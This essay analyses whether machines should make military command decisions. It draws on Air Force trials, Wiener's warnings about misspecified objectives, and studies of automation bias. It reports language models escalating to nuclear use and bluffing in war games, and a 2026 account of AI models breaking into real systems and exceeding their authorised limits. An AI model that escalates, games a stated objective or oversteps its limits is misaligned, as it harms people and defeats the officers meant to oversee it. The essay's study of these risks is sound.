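In 2025 the US Air Force compared people and software in a series of experiments called DASH, held near Las Vegas. The people were battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to tasks as a fight develops. Teams with and without software from several companies worked on the same kinds of problem and proposed "courses of action", short plans for who should do what.

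Major General Robert Claude, who was involved in the programme, described one comparison at a conference that September. The software produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while the human team produced three in about 16 minutes. He added that the software's plans might not all be workable.

The Air Force later published more favourable figures from the series. The best software was up to 90 per cent faster than the usual methods, and 97 per cent of its plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met both criteria.

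The difference in speed is too large to dismiss, and it matters in a fight that changes every few minutes. I would be more cautious about the 97 per cent, because it comes from the best of several programs. Choosing the best performer after a test makes any group look better, so a fair comparison would set the best program against the best human team, or the average program against the average team.

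Forty-eight per cent is surprisingly low for professionals doing something close to their ordinary job. They may have been working with unfamiliar tools or under unusual time pressure, or the judges may have rejected plans for small omissions that an experienced crew would correct anyway. At that rate, a team that writes three plans has an 86 per cent chance of at least one that works (1 − 0.52³), if the plans fail independently of one another. A commander can carry out only one plan at a time, so having one good plan matters more than the percentage that pass.

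Someone also has to find the good plan among those the software produces. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan properly, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the human team took to write three. The officer could check only the plan the software ranks first, but would then be relying on its ranking as well as its plans. Senior officers who tried the Naval Tactical Data System in 1962 had the same difficulty when its recommendations appeared before they had time to think.

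A plan can also be workable without being good. Judges can confirm that an aircraft has enough fuel and the right weapon without knowing whether the plan will fool the enemy. To find that out, the Air Force would have to test the plans in war games against opponents who were trying to defeat them.

### Language models in a crisis

Language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can play a side in a war game without anyone writing rules for the side's decisions. Researchers can describe a crisis in ordinary English and ask for the next move. Unlike the 1960s programs, a model will respond to an event nobody foresaw, but its objectives are much harder to identify because no programmer has written them down.

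Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight imaginary countries, all played by copies of the same language model, acted over 14 simulated days. Each could choose from 27 actions, from negotiation to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tried five models and three starting scenarios: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

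All five models tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and some built up their weapons even when the game began calmly. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that its developer, OpenAI, had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, which suggests that such training makes a large difference.

The design may have exaggerated the tendency. Because one model played every country, a slightly suspicious player faced seven others that were just as suspicious. The study also had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people given the same options would have been calmer.

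Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate such teams in the same crisis. People and models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices also varied with the scenario, the model used, and whether the researchers asked for a decision directly or had the model simulate the team's discussion first.

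The simulated players disagreed surprisingly little in their discussions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results, although it should have made a large one. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to stand in for a particular enemy. Newport's officers had the same trouble playing Soviet admirals, but a person told to play a pacifist would presumably at least attack less often.

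The models in both studies are now old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then chose its action. This let the models bluff, which they often did.

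In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for a battlefield and not for destroying cities. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model surrendered or gave way completely, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end, but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

That last result is probably the most useful, because it compares the same model under two conditions. A model could therefore pass many open-ended tests and then behave quite differently under a time limit, and real crises often have one. M-5 also behaved well in a drill before it attacked real ships in a war game, but the scriptwriters invented the reason for that change.

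The figure of 20 games in 21 is harder to interpret. Payne designed the scenarios to study nuclear crises, so every game began with two nuclear powers in a serious dispute and a list of moves that included nuclear weapons. Including extreme options in such a list can make them seem normal. The result doesn't mean that a model would use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of ordinary naval disputes. Because no people played the same games, it also doesn't show that the models were more reckless than human leaders would have been.

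Even a comparison with human experts has limits. McHugh warned in 1966 that war games lack the real tension and responsibility of combat, and an expert who orders an imaginary strike doesn't face its consequences. Models that match the experts therefore match how people play a game, which may differ from how they would act in a war. Language models may also be influenced by the many novels, histories and strategy books in their training text in which crises end in war. A model may follow the pattern of those texts instead of choosing what would best serve the country it plays.

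These objections weaken any claim that language models are generally more warlike than people, but they don't make the models safer to use as planners. If a few words in the instructions, a deadline or a different list of options can change the recommended action, a commander needs to know how the advice would change under other reasonable descriptions of the same crisis. A staff could test this by giving the model twenty versions of the situation that differ only in wording. If it recommends a blockade in eleven and negotiation in nine, whoever wrote the description is largely determining the choice.

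## The arguments for and against trusting a machine's command decisions

A language model whose advice changes with the wording of the question is hard to trust, but so is an admiral who has slept for three hours in two days. Choosing between them means comparing them on a particular kind of decision. The case for the machine has four steps:

1. Some command decisions come too fast, or involve too many contacts, for officers to handle well.
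2. A machine makes fewer mistakes in those decisions than officers do.
3. Its mistakes are no worse in kind than theirs.
4. So the machine should make those decisions.

The argument doesn't require the machine to understand what it is doing. Kirk's complaint that M-5 could not make value judgements therefore counts against the machine only if that inability leads to more mistakes or worse ones.

### A naval officer's case in 1961

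In March 1961, seven months before the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) began its sea trial, a student at the Naval War College worked out which decisions a computer ought to make in a paper titled *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea*. The College's archives name R. E. Fowler as the author. The paper often cites a lecture on NTDS that a Commander R. E. Fowler gave at the College in 1960. If they were the same man, as seems likely, he knew the system well and probably wanted it to succeed.

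Fowler divided problems into puzzles, which have one correct answer that can be calculated, and difficulties, which have no final answer. Working out the effect of a nuclear weapon on a given target is a puzzle, but deciding how to use such weapons in a war is a difficulty. He also separated decisions an officer must make at once in response to a sudden event from those the officer has time to plan, a distinction he took from a lecture by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon.

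The best candidates for automation were problems that arise suddenly and often, in much the same form. An officer under attack must solve them quickly, while a program can contain the work of several capable people who had months to think. A program would also give every ship the same standard of decision without overloading junior officers with written instructions. Fowler did not expect a computer to do better than an officer who had plenty of time, because he thought its decisions could be no better than the program people gave it.

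His hypothetical machine lists the possible actions, predicts the outcomes of each and their probabilities, assigns every outcome a value, and applies a rule to choose one action. He illustrated it with a commuter deciding whether to drive to work or take the bus.

| Choice | Outcome | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Home early | 0.850 | $0 |
| Drive | Late because of traffic | 0.145 | $1 |
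| Drive | Accident | 0.005 | $500 |
| Bus | Home early | 0.100 | $0 |
| Bus | Late after missing a connection | 0.900 | $1 |

The commuter would drive if considering only the most likely outcome of each choice, but take the bus to guard against the worst outcome. Comparing average costs also favours the bus, at $0.90 a day against about $2.65 for driving (0.145 × $1 + 0.005 × $500). But if the commuter valued an accident at less than $151, driving would have the lower average cost, even though the traffic and the bus were the same.

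A navy would have to put values on ships and lives in the same way, and Fowler called this the machine's main weakness. He imagined a scale on which losing one aircraft carrier equalled destroying ten enemy submarines, but admitted that the Navy had no valid scale of military worth. Assigning weapons to attackers also depended on such values. The program could send each free weapon against whichever highly threatening target would release its bombs or missiles soonest, but Fowler's measure of threat included how much damage the target could do. To rank an attack on a carrier above one on a destroyer, a programmer would have to compare the value of the two crews.

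Fowler's list of decisions that might be worth automating included identifying aircraft and submarines, and deciding to fire at ballistic missiles. Identification has a correct answer, since a contact is either an airliner or a fighter, but the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns show that calculation can still miss it when the inputs are bad. Fowler wanted people to be able to overrule the machine, but suggested a time limit so that a hesitant officer would not waste the seconds the machine had saved.

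### Too fast for people

Lack of time is a good reason to let a ship fire automatically at a sea-skimming missile, but it did not justify the USS Vincennes shooting down Iran Air Flight 655.

It also says nothing about whether the machine is any good. A machine that tossed a coin would be faster than any captain.

Commanders are sometimes short of time because of their own choices. A captain who patrols 20 miles off a hostile coast gets less warning than one who stays 100 miles off. Rival navies can also shorten each other's time. Suppose two navies each need a minute to decide whether to fire. If one automates the decision and needs only ten seconds, the other must do the same or risk losing its ships first. Both then have a sound reason to delegate the decision to a machine, but neither is safer than before, and their officers no longer have that minute to notice a mistake.

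### Formulas against experts

The best evidence that machines make fewer mistakes than people comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do, such as whether a released prisoner will commit another crime. An expert can study the information and form an opinion, or a clerk can put it into a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts.

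William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), using 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. The two did about equally well in the rest, so the popular summary that formulas beat experts is a little too strong. The formulas kept their advantage over more experienced experts. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, perhaps because they gave too much weight to their impression of the person.

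A formula's advantage probably comes largely from its consistency. If an expert applies a sensible rule unevenly because of tiredness and mood, a formula that applies the same rule every time will do better than the expert who supplied it. This supports Fowler's hope that a program would outperform an officer under stress.

But the studies covered work that differs from battle. Researchers could fit a formula to many past cases whose outcomes they knew, and the new cases resembled the old ones. Patients and prisoners may lie, but they rarely study the formula to defeat it. A navy has few battles to learn from, often with no agreed record of what happened in them, and its enemy adapts.

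Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. A formula may correctly predict that a professor usually goes to the cinema on a Friday, but anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should expect him to stay at home. Similarly, a ship's formula might treat any aircraft descending towards the ship from an enemy airfield as an attacker, even an airliner with an engine on fire. Meehl still thought that experts should overrule formulas very rarely, because they believe they have found such exceptions far more often than they have.

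Some work at sea resembles the work in these studies. A navy could collect hundreds of thousands of radar tracks of aircraft whose identity it later confirmed, then fit a formula to their courses, heights, speeds and radio replies. The formula might well identify ordinary peacetime traffic better than a tired watch team. No navy has a comparable record for deciding when to attack another fleet.

### Twenty ships and one program

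A machine that makes fewer mistakes than captains can still pose a greater risk to a fleet, because every ship may be running the same program and fail at the same time. Suppose twenty ships come under attack, and each captain independently has a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous error. The expected number of errors is one, and the chance of five or more is about one in 400. Now suppose all twenty ships use a program that fails in 1 per cent of attacks, but fails on every ship at once. The expected number of errors drops to 0.2, but the chance of twenty errors together is one in 100. A country that could replace one ship but not its whole fleet might reasonably prefer the captains.

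These numbers are invented, and real failures would fall between the two cases because ships encounter different conditions. But shared faults do happen. One wrong instruction stopped all three of the Oriskany's computers, and the Gettysburg's identification fault also appeared in other ships. An enemy who discovered such a fault could also choose when to exploit it. However, programmers who find it can correct it throughout the fleet, whereas each new generation of captains must learn to avoid the last one's mistakes.

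Machine errors can also be harder to anticipate than human ones. An experienced captain knows roughly what mistakes a tired lieutenant makes and can watch for the signs, but nobody aboard the Enterprise expected M-5 to attack an ore freighter.

Even if a machine makes fewer errors than an officer, and no worse ones, it shouldn't necessarily decide alone. An officer working with the machine might do better than either would alone, as Lenat and Eurisko did in the fleet tournament. Or the officer might keep overruling good advice after wrongly judging that the case is an exception. A navy would have to test the officer and machine together, since their separate scores don't predict their combined performance.

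### Wiener's case against

The case against delegation is just as short:

1. No order states everything that the person giving it wants.
2. A machine pursues the objective as somebody stated it.
3. A fast machine acts before anyone can correct it.
4. So nobody should delegate a decision whose results cannot be reversed.

The ideas come mostly from Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article he adapted from a December 1959 lecture. He was responding to people who thought that machines necessarily stay under human control because humans build them. Wiener agreed that people can probably work out eventually what any machine is doing, but argued that they may take longer to understand it than the machine takes to finish, so their criticism would come too late.

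He compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can't sense their position and so cannot stand up. An officer who has a working off switch but doesn't know when to use it is in much the same state.

Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. Such a program scores each possible move with a formula like

score = a × pieces gained + b × freedom to move + c × control of the board

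and plays the move with the highest score. A simple program keeps the weights a, b and c fixed. A learning program stops from time to time, goes back over games it has won and lost, and changes the weights to those that would have fitted the wins best. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Fowler's assumption that a computer could not decide better than people with plenty of time was therefore already doubtful when he wrote it.

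A learning machine for nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. Wiener warned that if the rules for winning the games differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" and destroyed the nation.

In an invented game, a side gains 10 points for each enemy warship it sinks and loses 5 for each of its own ships lost. A cautious plan that sinks three ships and loses one scores 25 points, while a reckless plan that sinks twelve and loses eighteen scores 30. A machine that learns from this game will learn to be reckless, even if its own fleet has only twenty ships. If the penalty for a lost ship were 10 points, the cautious plan would win by 20 to minus 60.

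Wiener returned to the subject in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*, where he wrote that the games must define winning by the values people would hold in a real war. People can talk themselves into calling a disaster a victory, but they cannot expect a machine to make the same emotional compromises. The point applies to any planner that learns from simulated battles, including one that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

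### What an order leaves out

Orders are incomplete, whether they are given to machines or to people. Officers usually fill the gaps from a shared sense of what the captain would want, as with the lifeboat.

Fowler's paper contains a good example of such a gap, although he used it to explain game theory. A carrier and a cruiser sail one behind the other, and an attacking aircraft cannot tell which is which. If the aircraft attacks the carrier, the carrier has an 80 per cent chance of surviving when it is behind the cruiser and 60 per cent when it is in front. Choosing the order at random, with the carrier behind two times in three, gives the carrier an 86⅔ per cent chance of survival even against the enemy's best reply, which is better than always keeping it behind, the choice that seems best.

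The only objective in this calculation is to protect the carrier, so the lives of the cruiser's crew are given no weight. If the carrier always sails behind, an enemy who knows this never attacks the cruiser. Under the better plan, he attacks the cruiser four times in nine. If the cruiser would survive 80 per cent of those attacks, the plan lowers the risk of losing the carrier by nearly 7 percentage points but raises the risk of losing the cruiser from zero to nearly 9 per cent. An admiral might accept that exchange, but he should at least know about it before he adopts the plan.

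The claim that a machine pursues the objective as stated was almost literally true of programs in 1960. It is less true of language models, which fill in much of what an instruction leaves out. A current model with orders to catch the tide would probably stop for a lifeboat even without a rule about lifeboats. But its decision would depend on what it had learned in training, which nobody can write down exactly.

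In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests, some of which were misconfigured. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model after internal tests in which it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. These cases show that even a capable system can misjudge or disregard the limits of its assignment, although none of the models was commanding a ship.

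Wiener's point about speed matters more for some decisions than others. A program may write a battle plan in ten seconds, but an admiral can still take an hour to read it. When a missile is already in flight, officers have much less time to review a program's decision.

The weakest part of the argument is its conclusion, because doing nothing can be irreversible too. A ban on delegating irreversible decisions would forbid an automatic gun to fire by itself, but leaving the gun on standby, as the Stark's crew did, can also lead to deaths. The argument does support leaving a decision to people when they have time to make it and a mistake would be permanent. When they don't have time, somebody has to compare the likely deaths with and without delegation before the attack begins.

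Many people at the time objected to machines on different grounds. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes how the decade's intelligent machines led people to look for the core of humanity in feelings instead of intelligence. McCoy's remark about compassion at the end of the M-5 episode fits this view. Wiener's argument is harder to dismiss because it would apply even to a machine with feelings, if the machine was fast and had the wrong objective.

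### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the part reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules.

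Wiener had invited the reply that machines want nothing. He had compared a capable machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up controlling his Roman master, and had taken seriously the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate people. The reply would be a good answer if the danger were that machines might want to rule.

However, no step in the case against delegation requires the machine to have a will. Samuel's reply doesn't dispute that orders are incomplete or address machines that act too fast to be corrected. He agrees with Wiener that a machine pursues the goal somebody stated. His idea of subsidiary intentions is even a fair description of M-5's self-defence.

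Samuel and Wiener's underlying disagreement was about what it means to put something into a machine. Everything Samuel's checkers program did followed from its instructions and the games it had played, so in that sense he had put it all in. But he had not chosen the final weights, and if he could have predicted them, the program would not have needed to learn them. A programmer also put in the faulty instruction that stopped the Oriskany's computers, though nobody intended the result. Samuel is right about where a machine's behaviour comes from, but Wiener is right that this doesn't make the behaviour predictable, which a captain needs it to be.

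Samuel never changed his mind. In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) accused him of developing an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in later life. This seems unfair, given what Wiener usually said. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he agreed that computers might get the upper hand, but only if people failed to take a realistic attitude.

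Samuel preferred Wiener's 1952 opinion that the only danger in machines was that they would embody human stupidity and shortcomings. He also complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". He has a point about blame, but a badly chosen objective is one of those failings, and it can sink the ship no matter who is at fault.

### Judgement without rules

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a different objection, about whether machines could do the work at all. He argued that experts don't reach their judgements by following rules, so programmers could not find rules that would reproduce them. A strong chess player sees that one part of the board looks weak, often without being able to say why, and only then works through a few possible moves rather than thousands. Similarly, a watch officer may slow down for a group of fishing boats before he can say what is odd about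 them.

Dreyfus thought that computers lacked this background awareness and the human ability to tell what is essential in a situation. He pointed to programs for playing games, translating and recognising patterns, which had progressed quickly at first and then stalled.

Some of the people building such programs had already admitted part of this. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wrote that the basis on which a person classifies things is often "unknown even to himself". Burck concluded that a researcher would still have to specify that basis to make a machine do the same.

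That conclusion turned out to be wrong. Engineers can teach a modern learning system to recognise a fishing boat without describing what one looks like. They show it many thousands of labelled pictures, and a procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the system until its answers match the labels.

Seymour Papert of MIT had seen room for this kind of answer. In a heading of his reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he asked whether the behaviour of computers can itself be formalised. A learning system follows rules because every step is arithmetic, yet nobody can turn those steps into a short rule that an officer would recognise. Judgement could therefore be rule-following at one level and not at another. If so, Dreyfus could be right about how experts think but wrong that a digital computer can't match them.

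Chess provided the clearest test of this question. In 1959 friends of Wiener's expected a machine to play master chess within 10 to 25 years, and the machine Belle earned the American master title in 1983. Dreyfus had lost to a program called Mac Hack in 1967. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, which was not how Dreyfus thought experts played. AlphaZero, in 2017, learned by playing against itself with no human advice on strategy. It beat the leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, which looks much more like an expert noticing where the board is weak.

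Learning systems have therefore overcome Dreyfus's objections for games with fixed rules, and very largely for recognising objects and speech. Language models have gone further than he would have expected in situations that nobody reduced to rules beforehand. He had said that some advances would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only existing example. The new systems borrow loosely from the brain, but they run on ordinary digital machines.

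His claim that computers could not tell the essential from the inessential is harder to settle. Models sometimes do this, picking out the one detail that matters in a difficult report, and sometimes fail, recommending a blockade or negotiation depending on how the same report is phrased. A navy would want to know how often each happens in the situations its officers face.

Success at learning also makes a program harder for a commander to check. Fowler insisted that a commander who relies on a program must understand and approve its criteria for deciding. A commander could have done so with the rule for assigning weapons, which fits in a sentence, and objected if it ignored the missile under an aircraft's wing. A learning system gives him no such rule to read, so he can only try it on many cases and infer its criteria from its answers.

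## Whether a human supervisor can correct the machine, and who answers for it

A commander who can't tell what criteria a learning system uses can still reject its recommendations. Most navies chose this compromise from the start, letting the machine recommend actions while a person decides. The Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) worked this way in 1961, and the crew of the USS Vincennes ran Aegis this way in 1988. It should combine a computer's speed with an officer's judgement, and it leaves somebody aboard to answer for the result. Both benefits depend on the officer being able to tell when the machine is wrong.

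### What each partner was supposed to do

Paul Fitts's list of what people and machines each do better comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), by Fitts, Henneman and colleagues. The ten psychologists thought people were better at improvising, reasoning inductively, exercising judgement, detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns and recalling relevant facts from long ago. They thought machines were better at working quickly, reasoning deductively, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once.

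Fitts and colleagues warned against having the machine do the routine work while a person watches for mistakes. They called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping a person alert. Experiments had shown that people with little to do become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. If the machine then fails, they can't take over sensibly unless they already know what the traffic is doing.

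The psychologists wanted machines to monitor people, rather than have people monitor machines. Railways already did something similar, with people keeping the trains moving while automatic equipment guarded against collisions. On a ship, the officer would choose the course and a machine would sound an alarm if it led towards another vessel, which is roughly what a radar plotting aid does. According to the foreword to their report, some readers might question this view, and the psychologists asked for tests in places such as power plants and military lookout posts.

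The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a closer partnership. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He would spend hours plotting graphs, then see the answer as soon as they were plotted. He admitted that one man's diary was a poor sample, but any officer who had worked on a maneuvering board would have recognised the experience. Licklider wanted the computer to do the preparation while people set the goals, asked the questions and judged the results.

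People would also deal with situations that nobody had programmed for because they were so unlikely. Licklider pointed out that many small probabilities can add up to a large one. Suppose a ship could meet any of 1,000 emergencies, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance on a given day. The chance of meeting at least one is about 1 per cent a day, but about 84 per cent over a six-month deployment.

Licklider also considered how a commander might use a computer to direct a battle. With the machines of 1960, the commander would formulate the problem on the first day, spend the second with a programmer, and wait until the following week for a sheet of numbers 20 feet long, by which time the battle would be over. Company presidents could leave computers to their staff because business usually moves slowly enough for briefings. But a military commander might need to talk to the computer himself, because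 he could not count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision and was unlikely to leave his work to learn to type.

The Pentagon took an interest in this kind of work. According to Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, its research agency set up an office in 1962 as a step towards a flexible system of military command and control, and Licklider was the office's first director.

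The partnership could help a commander with ten minutes to change a battle plan, which is long enough to ask a computer several questions and dispute its answers, but it could not help a captain with 32 seconds to stop a missile. Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last forever. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980, and conceded that they would probably dominate in the distant future.

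### When overruling does harm

Suppose a machine gives the wrong answer in 2 per cent of cases. Its supervisor corrects 70 per cent of those errors but also overrules 5 per cent of the machine's correct answers. These are the results in 1,000 cases.

| | Machine is right (980 cases) | Machine is wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accepts the answer | 931 correct results | 6 errors |
| Supervisor overrules the answer | 49 errors | 14 correct results |

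The machine alone would have made 20 errors. The machine and supervisor together make 55, an error rate of 5.5 per cent. The supervisor is fairly good at the job, but the machine is right 49 times as often as it is wrong, so the supervisor has far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. The supervisor overrules the machine 63 times, and is right to do so only 14 times.

If e is the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the supervisor catches, and w the share of its correct answers that the supervisor wrongly overrules, supervision reduces the number of errors only when

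c × e > w × (1 − e)

This supervisor's corrections would improve the results only if the machine were wrong more than once in 15 cases. An officer who corrected an older machine well could therefore make the results worse after the navy installs a better one.

However, this count treats all errors as equally serious. The supervisor prevents 14 errors and adds 49, so supervision is still worthwhile if each error prevented would have done more than three and a half times as much harm as each error added. Suppose the machine's errors are proposals to shoot down airliners, and the supervisor's errors let hostile aircraft come a few miles closer before the crew looks again. Almost anyone would accept 49 delays to save 14 airliners. Against a sea-skimming missile, wrongly refusing to fire could lose the ship, so the same supervisor would endanger the crew.

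A navy can also limit the harm by deciding what the supervising officer may overrule. If the officer can stop a shot but can't order one against the machine's recommendation, the officer's interventions can't cause the ship to fire on a friend.

The example treats the supervisor's two rates as fixed, but they usually change together. A more suspicious officer will catch more errors but also reject more good advice. The only way to find out how much officers trust the machine in practice is to watch people work with one that is sometimes wrong.

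### How people treat an automatic adviser

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some people a computer that monitored a simulated flight and recommended actions, while others did the same work without it. They wrote in their summary that the people without the computer did better. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives less one-sided figures.

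Eighty students each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight runs of about eight minutes each, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students had learned beforehand that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

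| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gained the students about 11 correct responses when it worked and lost them about 6 when it didn't. (The "about 6" is the column's total minus its other figures, and any response to an unannounced event counted as correct.) At those rates, the aid would have to fail in about one case in five before people were better off without it, assuming they kept relying on it just as much.

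The students followed, on average, nearly four of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though the contrary evidence was on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated these results as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. That is fair if the few events the aid gets wrong are the ones that kill people, which may well be the case on a warship.

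Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or fail to act when it gives no warning, despite other evidence that it is wrong. The students had little at stake, but professionals show the same bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment that predates the students', in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. When an automatic checklist specified the wrong engine to shut down, 75 per cent of them shut it down, compared with 25 per cent when they used a traditional checklist.

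Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's test of 144 students. The 96 who worked in pairs did no better than the 48 who worked alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to do, so the test did not isolate the effect of having another person check, but a second officer on a busy bridge has other work too. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must check. Students who had automation bias explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events the aid had missed.

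In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that both experts and novices monitor automation badly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't solve the problem. The crew in a combat information center has many competing tasks during an attack.

Evidence on people working with recent AI is thinner. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and described research on modern workplaces as limited. In the closest military parallel, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew most were better balanced. This suggests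 that a short course on AI could make officers trust it more without making them much better at judging when to trust it. But the participants were members of the public, and the study compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, so it did not test the effect of training.

Some supervisors interfere too much instead. A 1972 paper by Sinaiko reported that people let a computer assign most tasks when their workload was light, but overruled it much more often under heavy load. A navy would want the opposite, since a busy officer has the least time to improve on the computer's answer.

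Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias that need different remedies. In the weak form, the operator never looks at contrary evidence that is readily available. In the strong form, the operator sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway. A better display or an alarm could help with the weak form, but would be less help to someone like the Royal Majesty's second officer, who heard the lookouts' warnings and still believed the satellite position.

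For the strong form, they suggest programs that make operators think again by questioning their reasons or presenting evidence against the recommendation. That might work well for an admiral reviewing a battle plan, but an officer with 20 seconds to authorise a missile would lose much of that time to the first question.

They also cite the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as an example of automation bias, because the operators followed the system's classifications even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. I find this example less convincing, because the crews could know that the system made mistakes and still have very little evidence that a particular contact was friendly.

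### Keeping the skill to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine is hard even for conscientious people. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task" because the navy or company installed the machine to make decisions better or faster than a person could. The operator can't check each decision in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

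The first problem is vigilance, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The US fleet's 1945 manual had set the same limit for radar operators. An automatic alarm can monitor for longer, but somebody has to notice when it fails, and the operator is unlikely to if it has worked for months.

A supervisor who does notice the failure may not know enough about the situation to act. Operators in some factories arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing. Officers change watches in much the same way. A captain called to the combat information center during an attack may have to decide without that preparation.

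The supervisor may also be out of practice. Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951 that a pilot who relied on the autopilot could lose the skill to fly by hand. Bainbridge added that the operator usually has to take over when something unusual is wrong, and so needs more skill than average. Early supervisors of automatic plants had learned their skills by running the plants manually, and she doubted that later generations would have the same skills.

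On 1 June 2009, for example, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots could have kept the plane flying, but one of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. It hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

In medicine, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced an AI aid, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without the aid. The two groups of patients may have differed, so the study doesn't prove that the aid caused the decline. If it did, the doctors lost skill within months.

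The same could happen with collision avoidance. Suppose an officer handles 1,000 encounters with other ships a year. If a program takes over 99 per cent of them, the officer is left with ten, probably the most difficult, and would have to handle them without ever having practised on the easy ones.

Officers can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In 2003 the US Navy cut most of the classroom training for new surface officers and sent them to sea with lessons on computer discs. It later restored some of the classes. After the fatal collisions of 2017, it tested 164 junior officers in ship-handling simulators and had concerns about all but 27. Automation didn't cause these weaknesses, but the tests show how little a navy may know about its officers' skills until it checks them.

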